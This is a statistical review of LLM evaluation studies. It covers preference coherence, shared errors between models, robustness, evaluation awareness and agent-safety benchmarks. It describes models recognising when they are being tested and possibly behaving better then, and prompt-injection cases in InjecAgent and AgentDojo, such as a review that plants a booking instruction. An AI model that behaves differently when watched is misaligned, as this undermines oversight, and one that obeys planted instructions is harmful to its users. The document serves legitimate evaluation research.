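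When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 90.8% to 99.4% of the time. Across the 15 configurations with both results, this accuracy has a correlation of only 0.15 with the main score. Failure to understand the ladders therefore can't explain most of the differences between models.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the drops either, because it would affect all subjects equally. With reasoning off, models scored 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion, compared with 68% on life and species. However, noise has more effect when two options are close in value, so it may not affect all subjects equally. The comparison also uses few ladders, with three for personal freedom, one for religion and four for life and species.

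Another weakness of the main score is that it counts flat curves as coherent. A model that prefers some comparison statement to all seven versions passes without responding to the ladder at all. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curve was nearly flat. With reasoning on, it had a statistically significant upward trend in only 58.0% of cases, the lowest share of any configuration. Across all 16 configurations, the main score and the share of significant trends correlate at −0.54. Some models may therefore score well because they are decisive rather than because they respond consistently to better outcomes.

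Reasoning raised the score by 17 to 33 percentage points at all three sizes of GPT-5.4. It made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM's score dropped by almost nine points. The benefit may therefore depend on the model family.

Among the GPT-5.4 models, Mini scored higher than the full-sized one whether reasoning was on or off. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, may make preferences more coherent, but there is little evidence for this. Nano is smaller than Mini but scored lowest of the three, and the models may differ in many other ways. A direct test would train two copies of the same small model, one by distillation, and compare them on the ladders.

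### Whether the two results conflict

The results of Mazeika and colleagues and of Ajayi and colleagues are compatible because the two studies test different kinds of choice. A drop on a ladder implies a cycle: the model prefers the mild recession to the moderate one, the moderate one to some other event, and that event to the mild one. But three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 will rarely include two that are so similar. A model can therefore have few cycles among random triples and still have many drops on ladders.

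The two studies also tested different sets of models. Ajayi and colleagues tested ten models and did not correlate the models' scores with a benchmark. Their evidence on scale comes mostly from three sizes of GPT-5.4 and a few comparisons across model families. Mazeika and colleagues included much weaker models, down to one with half a billion parameters. Coherence could rise steeply among weak models and then level off.

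*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted preferences for seven recent models in four domains, and average held-out accuracy ranged only from 93.4% to 95.6% across the models. The small model Qwen3.5-9B reached 93.6%, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. If small models now do this well, held-out accuracy can no longer show whether coherence rises with capability.

The full-sized GPT-5.4 did worse on the ladders than Mini, which casts doubt on the broader claim that value systems become more coherent as models grow. Running the ladders on the models from *Utility Engineering*, and measuring answer errors separately, would show whether the 2025 trend extends to these harder choices.

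## Shared mistakes between models of similar accuracy

Developers sometimes have language models check each other's work or vote on an answer. Both practices work best when the models make different mistakes. Like the Brier score, any measure of shared mistakes depends mathematically on accuracy, because two models that are nearly always right can rarely disagree.

If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their results match on 82%. Two independent models with 50% accuracy match on only 25% + 25% = 50%. The first pair looks much more alike, even though the models' mistakes are unrelated in both pairs.

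### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to compare image classifiers with people. For accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ it is

$$k = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share expected by chance. Independent models have a k of 0, and models whose results always match have a k of 1. If two models with 90% accuracy match on 88% of questions, k is 0.06/0.18 = 0.33. If two models with 50% accuracy match on 88%, k is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76.

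Even after this correction, k depends on accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that a difference in accuracy between two models limits how high k can go. For example, models with accuracies of 90% and 60% can match on at most 70% of questions, with both right on 60% and both wrong on 10%. They would match on 58% by chance, so k cannot exceed 0.12/0.42 = 0.29. For two perfect models, k is undefined because there are no errors to compare.

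### Taking account of the answers chosen

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) identify two further weaknesses of error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so models that fail on the same half of the questions have a k of 1 even if they never choose the same wrong option. It also ignores confidence. If one model gives option A a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, they count as choosing different answers, although their outputs are almost identical.

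Their own measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula for k but changes both ingredients. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own output probabilities:

$$c_{obs} = \text{average over questions of } \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

If every question has K options, and $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, the agreement expected by chance is

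$$c_{exp} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{K-1}$$

The second term assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

Two models can have a positive CAPA without sharing any wrong answers. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) give an example with six questions in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*. Both models get the same five right and miss the sixth, but they choose different wrong answers. Error consistency is 1 and CAPA is about 0.45, even though the models give the same answer only on the questions they both get right.

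### Do stronger models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy, then averaged each model's CAPA with models from other developers in its group. This grouping keeps differences in accuracy within a pair fairly small. On both benchmarks, more accurate models had a higher average CAPA. The trend held in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and most of the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Goel and colleagues conclude that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which would make them less useful for checking each other.

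*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in two collections of benchmark results, one with 349 models and one with 71. The study looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly, so agreement on right answers could not affect the result. Pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often.

The trend is therefore well supported, but adjusting for chance does not remove every effect of accuracy on it. Both error consistency and CAPA assume that independent models would each be right on a random selection of questions. But some questions are harder than others for almost every model, so even models with nothing else in common will tend to fail on the same ones.

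Suppose half the questions on a benchmark are easy, half are hard, and each has ten options. The two models in a pair have the same accuracy as each other on each half, but are otherwise independent and spread their wrong answers evenly across the nine wrong options.

| Pair of models | Accuracy on easy half | Accuracy on hard half | Overall accuracy | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
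| Weak | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Average | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Strong | 99% | 81% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Error consistency here equals the variance of accuracy across questions divided by a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy. For the average pair that is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. The weak models are close to guessing, so question difficulty hardly affects their accuracy. As accuracy rises from 20% to 50%, CAPA rises from 0.01 to 0.14, although the models share no flaw. These values are similar in size to those Goel and colleagues found when they compared real models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers, where CAPA ranged from 0.01 to 0.17.

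Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty could explain their trend. They grouped questions by the share of models that answered correctly and found that average CAPA was about the same at every level of difficulty, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. But this average combines weak and strong models, so it doesn't show whether CAPA still rises with capability among equally hard questions. Plotting the trend separately for each level of difficulty would be a more direct test.

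Accuracy can also affect which wrong answers models choose. A weak model may guess among all ten options, while a stronger one rules out the implausible ones and chooses among the few that remain. Greater accuracy would then make two models choose the same wrong answer more often. The assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly can be far from true. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

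Errors in a benchmark's answer key have an even stronger effect. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, two perfect models will each score 95% and give identical answers to the 5% of questions they are marked wrong on, so their CAPA will be 1. As models improve, errors in the key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

Some of the similarity probably comes from how developers train models. CAPA was 0.04 between a Falcon and a Llama base model of similar accuracy, and 0.17 between their instruction-tuned versions. The trend with capability was also steeper among instruction-tuned models. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar instruction data. But instruction tuning can also change accuracy, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of training and capability.

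Goel and colleagues also used partial correlations to test whether similarity between models predicts how they judge each other's answers after accounting for accuracy. They had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After adjustment for the judged model's accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the questions, so the remaining correlations may partly reflect differences in free-text accuracy.

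In another experiment, stronger models were trained on answers from weaker ones. The stronger model improved more when the two were less alike (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85). Adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35. In both experiments, accuracy explained much of the raw correlation but apparently not all of it.

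### Two capability controls for each pair

Tieman and Markou use a measure closer to the practical problem of models failing together. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. For each pair of models, they compared every answer from one with every answer from the other. They then divided the number of comparisons in which both gave the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one was wrong.

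This measure also depends on accuracy. If two models with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ fail independently, both are wrong in a share of those comparisons equal to

$$\frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2}$$

If two models' failures were independent, the share of questions missed by at least one model that both would miss is 5% when each has 90% accuracy and 33% when each has 50%. Tieman and Markou multiply this share by the probability that two wrong answers match, which they estimate from the other 36 models' wrong answers. They subtract the result from the observed agreement and rescale, as in error consistency. Unlike CAPA, this adjustment accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. But it still assumes that the two models' failures are independent across questions, so differences in question difficulty can raise the score.

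They wanted to know whether models that write differently fail together less often. They measured differences in writing by running the compression program mentioned earlier on responses to 100 open-ended prompts. They also shuffled the bytes of each response and removed the part of the difference that could be predicted from the shuffled texts, leaving mainly differences in how the text is ordered.

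Tieman and Markou compare pairs of models, so they control for both the pair's average accuracy (its level) and the difference between the two models' accuracies (its gap). Controlling for level alone is not enough, because a pair with accuracies of 90% and 50% has the same average as a pair with 70% each, but the first pair's results can match on at most 60% of questions, while the second pair's can match on all of them. Controlling for gap alone is not enough either, because a pair with 90% each and a pair with 50% each both have a gap of zero but very different chance agreement.

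Their estimates of the link between difference in writing and shared failure, averaged over the ten benchmarks, depend heavily on the control:

| Control | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Gap only | −0.037 |
| Level and gap | −0.148 |
| Capability, linear | −0.026 |
| Capability, quadratic | −0.110 |
| Capability, by rank | −0.143 |
| Level, gap and difference in meaning (main analysis) | −0.216 |

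The change from −0.037 to −0.148 is another example of suppression. Higher-level pairs must tend either to differ more in writing and share more failures, or to differ less and share fewer. Either pattern raises the correlation and hides a negative link between writing differences and shared failures among pairs at the same level.

The other comparison shows that the shape of the control matters as much as the choice of variables. A linear control assumes that each extra point of accuracy changes shared failure by the same amount. In the example with easy and hard questions, shared failure rose and then fell as accuracy increased. A straight line fitted to such a curve can be nearly flat, and the control then removes almost none of the effect of accuracy.

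A quadratic control can handle a relationship that rises and then falls, but a rank control can't. Tieman and Markou say their data support the rank version. Comparing only pairs of models within narrow ranges of accuracy would be a useful further check, because it requires no assumption about the shape of the relationship.

All the estimates are negative, so the direction of the link does not depend on these choices. But researchers who reported only the linear control would probably have concluded there was almost no link. Even −0.148 is a weak association, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ranks.

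### Why 703 pairs are not 703 observations

Each of the 38 models appears in 37 of the 703 pairs. If a model has an unusual writing style and makes unusual mistakes, all 37 of its pairs will reflect this. Treating the pairs as independent would therefore make the results look far too precise.

Tieman and Markou show the problem with a simple model in which each pair's score is the sum of a contribution from each of its two models and a remainder specific to the pair. With M models, the variance of the average score is

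$$\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{M(M-1)/2}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the models' contributions and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the remainder. Only the second part shrinks with the number of pairs. In their data, the models' contributions account for 59% of the rank variation in writing difference and between 61% and 85% of the variation in shared failure. At 60%, the average over 703 pairs is only about as precise as an average over 31 independent observations.

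They therefore resampled models rather than pairs. In each of 2,000 rounds, they drew 38 models at random, allowing repeats, formed all the pairs of different models, and recalculated the partial correlation with all the controls. The interval for each benchmark is the middle 95% of the results. In 300 simulations with no true link, this interval wrongly excluded zero 3% of the time, slightly less than the intended 5%.

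With the controls for level, gap and difference in meaning, the estimates were negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. The interval for the overall estimate of −0.216, from −0.309 to −0.122, is based instead on how much the estimates vary between benchmarks. It treats the ten estimates as independent although they all come from the same 38 models, so it could understate the uncertainty about results from a new set of models. Resampling individual models also doesn't account for similarities within a model family, which would require resampling whole families.

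### Stability that follows from high accuracy

Accuracy also limits how much a single model's answers can vary. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give the same answer when a question is presented differently. Nine open models answered 100 questions from each of six datasets. They answered each question 24 times, with variations in the wording, the number of worked examples, the random noise in the prompt and the randomness of the model's sampling. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

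Near-perfect accuracy guarantees some of this robustness. A model that is right 99% of the time across the 24 versions averages 0.24 errors per question, so it can make errors on at most 24% of the questions and must get every version right on at least 76%.

To allow for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared the models with a random baseline. If a model has accuracy $a$ and its success on each version is independent, it will be right on all 24 with probability $a^{24}$, which is 48% for an accuracy of 97% but less than 1% for 80%. The models were robust on many more questions than the baseline. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that models must classify as positive or negative, they were robust on 81% to 94% of questions, compared with 33% to 54% for the baseline.

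This baseline is too easy to beat, because it treats every question as equally hard and every version as an independent attempt. Suppose a model always answers 75% of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong. It is robust on at least 75% of questions, but the baseline is only 0.1%. Beating the baseline may therefore show only that a model tends to succeed or fail on the same questions each time.

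The definition of robustness also ties it to accuracy, even when accuracy is well below 100%. A model can be robust on a question only if it is right every time or repeats the same wrong answer. If it rarely repeats wrong answers, its robustness can't be much higher than its accuracy. Measuring how often a model repeats its wrong answers would better separate robustness from accuracy.

Much of the 92.4% must also come from differences between datasets, since average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA. It is therefore weak evidence about whether more capable models are more robust on the same questions. Comparing models with similar accuracy on one dataset gives better evidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and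 the smaller on 56%. Accuracy alone would not have shown this 22-point difference, although Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

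## Recognising a test: a correlation that survives a control for size

A model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, measured it in 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models that were better at recognising tests were less affected by how a harmful request was presented, and adjusting for model size hardly changed the correlation.

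### Six scores for each model

Six of the measurement approaches cover most of the models and give one score for each.

| Approach | What the researchers did | Score for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript detection | Asked the model whether each of 500 chat conversations came from an evaluation or from real use | AUROC |
| Format-controlled detection | Asked the same about 5,733 prompts, with benchmark-style and casual layouts in both groups | AUROC |
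| Internal probe | Looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates tests from real use | AUROC at the best layer |
| Harmful-request framing | Gave the model harmful requests in their original form and with four added framings, such as a claim that the situation is real | Change in how often it complies |
| Rewritten questions | Reworded 400 test and real-use prompts and had the model classify them again | Change in accuracy |
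| Announced test | Repeated transcript detection with an instruction that mentions testing | Change in AUROC |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test item gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714 on the transcripts, compared with 0.819 for people. Thirteen of the 37 models did no better than chance.

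The format-controlled prompts come from *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026). Using one model with 8 billion parameters, Devbunova trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual chats. This probe labelled 94.5% of real users' prompts as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark layout. A probe trained on benchmark questions and casual chats in both layouts made this mistake 7.2% of the time. Many of the models in the larger study also relied on layout. Gemma 2 9B Instruct, for example, scored 0.676 on the transcripts but 0.508 on the format-controlled prompts.

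### What the negative sign means

Only one of the 15 pairs among the six scores has a significant rank correlation. Transcript detection correlates at −0.79 with the framing score, which measures how much a model's compliance with harmful requests changes with the way they are presented. Models that are better at recognising tests therefore tend to be less swayed by the framing.

Nayan and colleagues interpret the result this way, and their interpretation fits their general formula for such gaps, which ignores the direction of the change. But they don't define each model's framing score exactly. If that score kept the direction, the same −0.79 could mean that better detectors become more cautious when a framing is added. The difference matters because two of the framings, the claim that the situation is real and a warning that a grader will assess the response, lowered average compliance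 by about five to six percentage points.

A model that is hard to sway isn't necessarily safe either, because one that complied with every harmful request, however it was framed, would get a perfect score for resistance.

### How much the control for size removes

After adjustment for the logarithm of parameter count, the correlation is −0.77. If size were the only link between the two scores, the product of its correlations with them would have to be −0.79, so at least one would need a magnitude of 0.89 or more. The adjusted correlation is consistent with much weaker correlations, such as +0.5 between size and detection and −0.3 between size and the framing score.

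This is good evidence that size doesn't explain the link. Detection also rose only modestly with size, by about 0.07 AUROC for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. The correlation is still −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone, so mixing base and instruction-tuned models doesn't fully explain it.

The evidence against general capability is much weaker. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of only 0.54 between parameter count and their general factor. Suppose capability fully explained the link between detection and the framing score, correlating at +0.89 with detection and −0.89 with the framing score, and size was related to both scores only through capability. Size would then correlate with them at +0.48 and −0.48, and controlling for it would still leave a partial correlation of −0.73 between them. There are too few models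 to distinguish that from the observed −0.77.

Capability would still need unusually strong correlations with both scores to explain the whole link between them. If those correlations were +0.8 and −0.8, adjusting perfectly for capability would leave a correlation of −0.42. If they were +0.7 and −0.7, it would leave −0.59. Correlations near 0.8 are plausible, since some of the safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* correlated that strongly with capability, so capability could explain a large part of the link without explaining all of it.

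Parameter count leaves out much of what makes one model better than another, because models of the same size differ in their training data, age and post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) shows the effect of post-training by comparing successive versions of the same Olmo 3 models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of responses with any sign that the model suspected a test rose from 0.5% to 3.7% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses. Probes also separated tests from real use better after that stage. The parameter count was the same throughout, so adjusting for size could not remove these differences.

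The correlation between size and performance also depends on which models are included. Across 17 models in *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, parameter count has a rank correlation of 0.68 with average score. Three of these models are proprietary, and their sizes are estimates. Among the 14 models with public sizes, no correlation between size and answer quality is significant.

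### Further controls

Nayan and colleagues adjust only for parameter count. They ran MMLU and a school arithmetic test on one model, to check that another experiment had not damaged it, but they report no capability control for the full panel. The obvious next step would be to adjust for a composite of ordinary benchmarks, since all the models are open and researchers could run the same benchmarks on each.

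*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between its main score and METR Time Horizons across 24 models. Adjusting for a capability index lowers the correlation to 0.74, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.87. This adjustment gives better evidence of a specific link than adjusting for size would, but according to the paper, this comparison was picked from many because its raw correlation was high.

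Nayan and colleagues could also adjust for how often each model complies with harmful requests in their original form. If a model complies with 5% of them, its compliance rate can fall by at most five percentage points when a framing makes it more cautious, whereas the largest drop was 44.3 points. Models with better safety training may therefore look resistant because they have less room to drop. If the same models also detect tests better, perhaps because their post-training was more careful, the two scores would correlate even if detection had no effect on compliance.

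Chance variation could add to this effect. An automated judge labelled 19,775 responses, an average of 113 for each combination of model and framing. With so few responses, compliance can differ by chance by several points between framings, and it varies more for a model that complies half the time than for one that almost always refuses. If the framing score ignores direction, these chance differences don't cancel out, so they raise the scores of the more compliant models.

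Release date and model family would be useful controls too. The Qwen3 models, for instance, are newer than the Qwen2 models in the panel, and their developer may have improved both reading comprehension and safety training between the two generations. Capability could be a confounder, because a model that reads well may both recognise a test from small clues and notice that a reworded request is still harmful.

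An experiment on a single model gives more direct evidence, because capability stays nearly constant. Nayan and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards the "test" side of the direction that separates tests from real use. The model's AUROC on the transcripts fell by 0.123, and the success rate of harmful requests rose by 7.5 percentage points. Its accuracy on MMLU fell by only 1.2 points. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects on detection and didn't raise the success rate.

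The same internal signal therefore seems to affect both detection and compliance in this model. But the experiment changed the overall level of compliance, while the −0.79 correlation is with how much compliance varies between framings. Repeating all five versions of the requests on the altered model would show whether compliance also varies more between framings when the model is worse at detecting tests.

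### Fifteen tests and related models

With 15 independent tests and no real correlations, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 54%. Nayan and colleagues correct for multiple testing in several other analyses but don't mention a correction for these 15 correlations. The main result would still be significant under the strictest common correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, because the reported p-value is below 0.001 and the threshold would be 0.0033.

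The other 14 correlations need more caution. With 32 to 36 models, a correlation must be about 0.34 or larger to be significant, so moderate correlations can easily go undetected. The two detection scores, from the transcripts and the format-controlled prompts, correlate at −0.18, with a 95% interval from about −0.50 to +0.18. This rules out the strong positive correlation we would expect from two good measures of one ability, but many of the other pairs could still be modestly correlated. The data support the claim that these scores are not interchangeable, which is weaker than Nayan and colleagues' conclusion that evaluation awareness is at least three weakly related things.

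The models are also related to one another. Each Qwen3 model appears twice, once with step-by-step reasoning turned on and once with it off. In the experiment with an announced test, which lists all its models, five Qwen3 models account for ten of the 35 entries. The two versions of each model differed by less than 0.015 in transcript AUROC, so the second adds almost no information about detection.

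The interval for −0.79 would run from about −0.62 to −0.89 if the 35 entries were independent, and from about −0.09 to −0.97 if only the seven families counted as independent. The right width is probably somewhere in between. A correlation within each family would help to narrow it down, but Nayan and colleagues don't report one.

### Why other studies find that awareness rises with size

The weak effect of size seems to conflict with a finding by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025). In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, they reported that awareness follows a power law in parameter count. They studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and scored each by how far its best probe's AUROC was from 0.5. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because of concerns that these had seen benchmark data in training. The Qwen models' scores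 did not rise with size. Of the ten other models they name, five are versions of Gemma 3, so the trend depends heavily on one family.

Chaudhary and colleagues took their probe method from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). In that paper, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues built a probe for every layer of one large model, picked the best probes using a set of labelled prompts, and then tested them on other data. Chaudhary and colleagues instead report the score they used to pick the best layer. The highest of several varying scores tends to rise as more scores are included, and larger models usually have more layers, so this selection alone could make the reported score increase somewhat with model size. Scores vary considerably between layers. When Nayan and colleagues used a similar method, a model's average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.66, while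 its best layer scored between 0.60 and 0.86.

Their table also lets us check the scaling claim on more models. Across its 36 entries, the best layer's AUROC has almost no correlation with the logarithm of parameter count (about −0.05). The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models do improve with size, from 0.68 at 1 billion parameters to 0.76 at 4 billion and 0.81 at 12 billion, but the Qwen3 models don't. A panel with many Gemma 3 models could therefore show a clear trend that is absent from a broader panel.

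*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family. Among six Qwen 2.5 models, the probe score rose from 0.711 for the smallest to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and was 0.730 at 32 billion. Among three Gemma 2 models, it fell steadily with size, from 0.756 to 0.586. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of agents that repeat failed actions, recommends relying on comparisons within families because models in a family have roughly the same training data. Manek's results show that the trend with size can still differ between families.

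Internal probes and direct questions can also rank the same models differently. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe score in Manek's panel, 0.873, but when Manek asked it to classify the prompts, it was right 50.8% of the time. It gave a usable answer to 60% of them, so trouble following the instructions may account for some of the gap. Gemma 2 27B was also near chance in Manek's test, at 50.7%, although the instruction-tuned version was among the best detectors in the 37-model study. A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use in its answer, including the layout of the prompt.

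Direct questions give the clearest upward trend among proprietary models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify conversations and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest of that company's tested models. But the models also differ in age and post-training, so this trend doesn't show the effect of size alone.

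Li and colleagues also found that using one fixed set of questions for every model, rather than questions chosen for each model, could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. The wording of the question can therefore matter as much as a tenfold increase in size did in the 37-model study.

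## Agent-safety benchmarks re-tested on a growing panel

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, the source of the R-Judge correlations quoted earlier, adjusts for models' scores on capability benchmarks rather than their size. Youting Wang and four co-authors, all independent researchers, reran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from nine developers. They also gave the models the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions, and used the average of the two standardised scores as a proxy for capability. They later extended part of the study to 41 models.

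Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. Several of their correlations shrank or changed sign when they switched to another metric or added models. They wrote down predictions before each stage, but the notes have no independent timestamps, and they planned each stage after seeing the previous stage's results. They therefore treat all the analyses as exploratory. They also ran each model only once on each benchmark.

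### What the four benchmarks measure

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 569 records of agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe. The tested model judges these records but does not act as an agent.

In the other three benchmarks, the model does act. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) measures whether an agent obeys instructions that a stranger has planted in the material it reads. In one case, a user asks about a dentist's reviews, one of the reviews contains an instruction to book an appointment, and the agent fails if it books one. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests the same weakness in simulated email, messaging, travel and bank accounts. It uses the final state of the accounts to determine whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's, or both.

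*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful multi-step tasks in which the user has bad intentions. An agent gets partial credit according to how many of a task's criteria it meets. Wang and colleagues subtract this score from 1, so that a higher number means a safer model.

Competence makes models look safer on some of these benchmarks and less safe on others. A weak model will misjudge many R-Judge records and so look less safe. On AgentHarm, a model that tries to do harm and fails scores as well as one that refuses. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that, among models in the same family that don't refuse, the more capable ones get higher harm scores. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and point out that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the planted instruction has misled them.

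InjecAgent's main score leaves out invalid outputs, such as those in the wrong format. This avoids counting incompetence as safety, but it leaves weak models with fewer scored cases. In the audit, the share of valid outputs ranged from 39% to 100% and correlated with capability at +0.55. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest share, resisted 32% of the attacks in its valid outputs. Its score would be 74% if every invalid output counted as safe and 12% if every one counted as a successful attack.

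### The choice of metric

Yuan and colleagues rank models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged records that are really unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags). Wang and colleagues point out that a model can get a good F1 without telling safe records from unsafe ones. In the release they used, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A model that calls every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is

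$$\frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.690$$

Five of the 21 models with valid verdicts scored lower than this, as did all 11 models in the original R-Judge study except GPT-4o.

Models that make opposite kinds of errors can also get nearly the same F1 score. In the published results, o3-mini labels 97% of the harmless records as safe but flags only about 55% of the unsafe ones. Llama 3.1 8B flags almost all the unsafe records but labels 4% of the harmless ones as safe. Both have an F1 of about 0.70.

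The link with capability depends heavily on which score the researcher picks:

| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Recall (unsafe records caught) | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Specificity (harmless records cleared) | +0.16 | +0.07 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, correlates more strongly with MMLU than either of them does. This can happen because models with higher recall tend to have lower specificity. Across the 18 models in the main results table, the rank correlation between the two is about −0.7. A model that readily calls records unsafe will have high recall and low specificity, however well it can tell safe records from unsafe ones. Averaging the two scores cancels much of the difference in how readily models call records unsafe, and leaves mainly the difference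 in how well they can tell the two kinds apart.

More capable models are better at telling safe records from unsafe ones, but they aren't consistently more or less likely to flag records as unsafe. So the low correlation for specificity doesn't mean that the link with capability comes only from catching unsafe records. Given the same verdicts, a researcher who used only specificity would conclude that R-Judge has little to do with capability, while one who used balanced accuracy would conclude the opposite.

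### Correlations that faded as the panel grew

The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 among the first nine models and 0.16 among 20. With nine independent models, a 95% confidence interval around 0.85 runs from about 0.4 to 0.97, so the drop is larger than we would expect if the later models resembled the first nine. The early figure probably depended on which models the researchers happened to test first.

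A second early result disappeared as the panel grew. Specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm correlated at −0.64 among the first seven models, but at +0.02 among 18. The early correlation had suggested a plausible trade-off, since a model that is quick to see danger might refuse harmful tasks but also judge harmless records unsafe.

To see how easily a small panel could mislead, Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. About a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about as often as two unrelated scores would. The +0.02 correlation is also imprecise, since leaving out one developer at a time moves it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

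The benchmarks clearly rank these 18 models differently, whatever the exact correlations are. Llama 3.1 8B is the safest of them on AgentHarm, with a score of 0.89, but has the lowest specificity on R-Judge and nearly the lowest resistance on InjecAgent. Its AgentHarm score may be high partly because a model this small tries some harmful tasks and fails. The disagreement between benchmarks is unlikely to come from chance differences between questions, because when Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's questions in half, the two halves ranked the models in almost the same order.

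Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, had already found little agreement among four such rankings. They tested 12 models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and a benchmark that measures whether agents break rules to meet a target. Kendall's W, their measure of agreement, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). W is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones.

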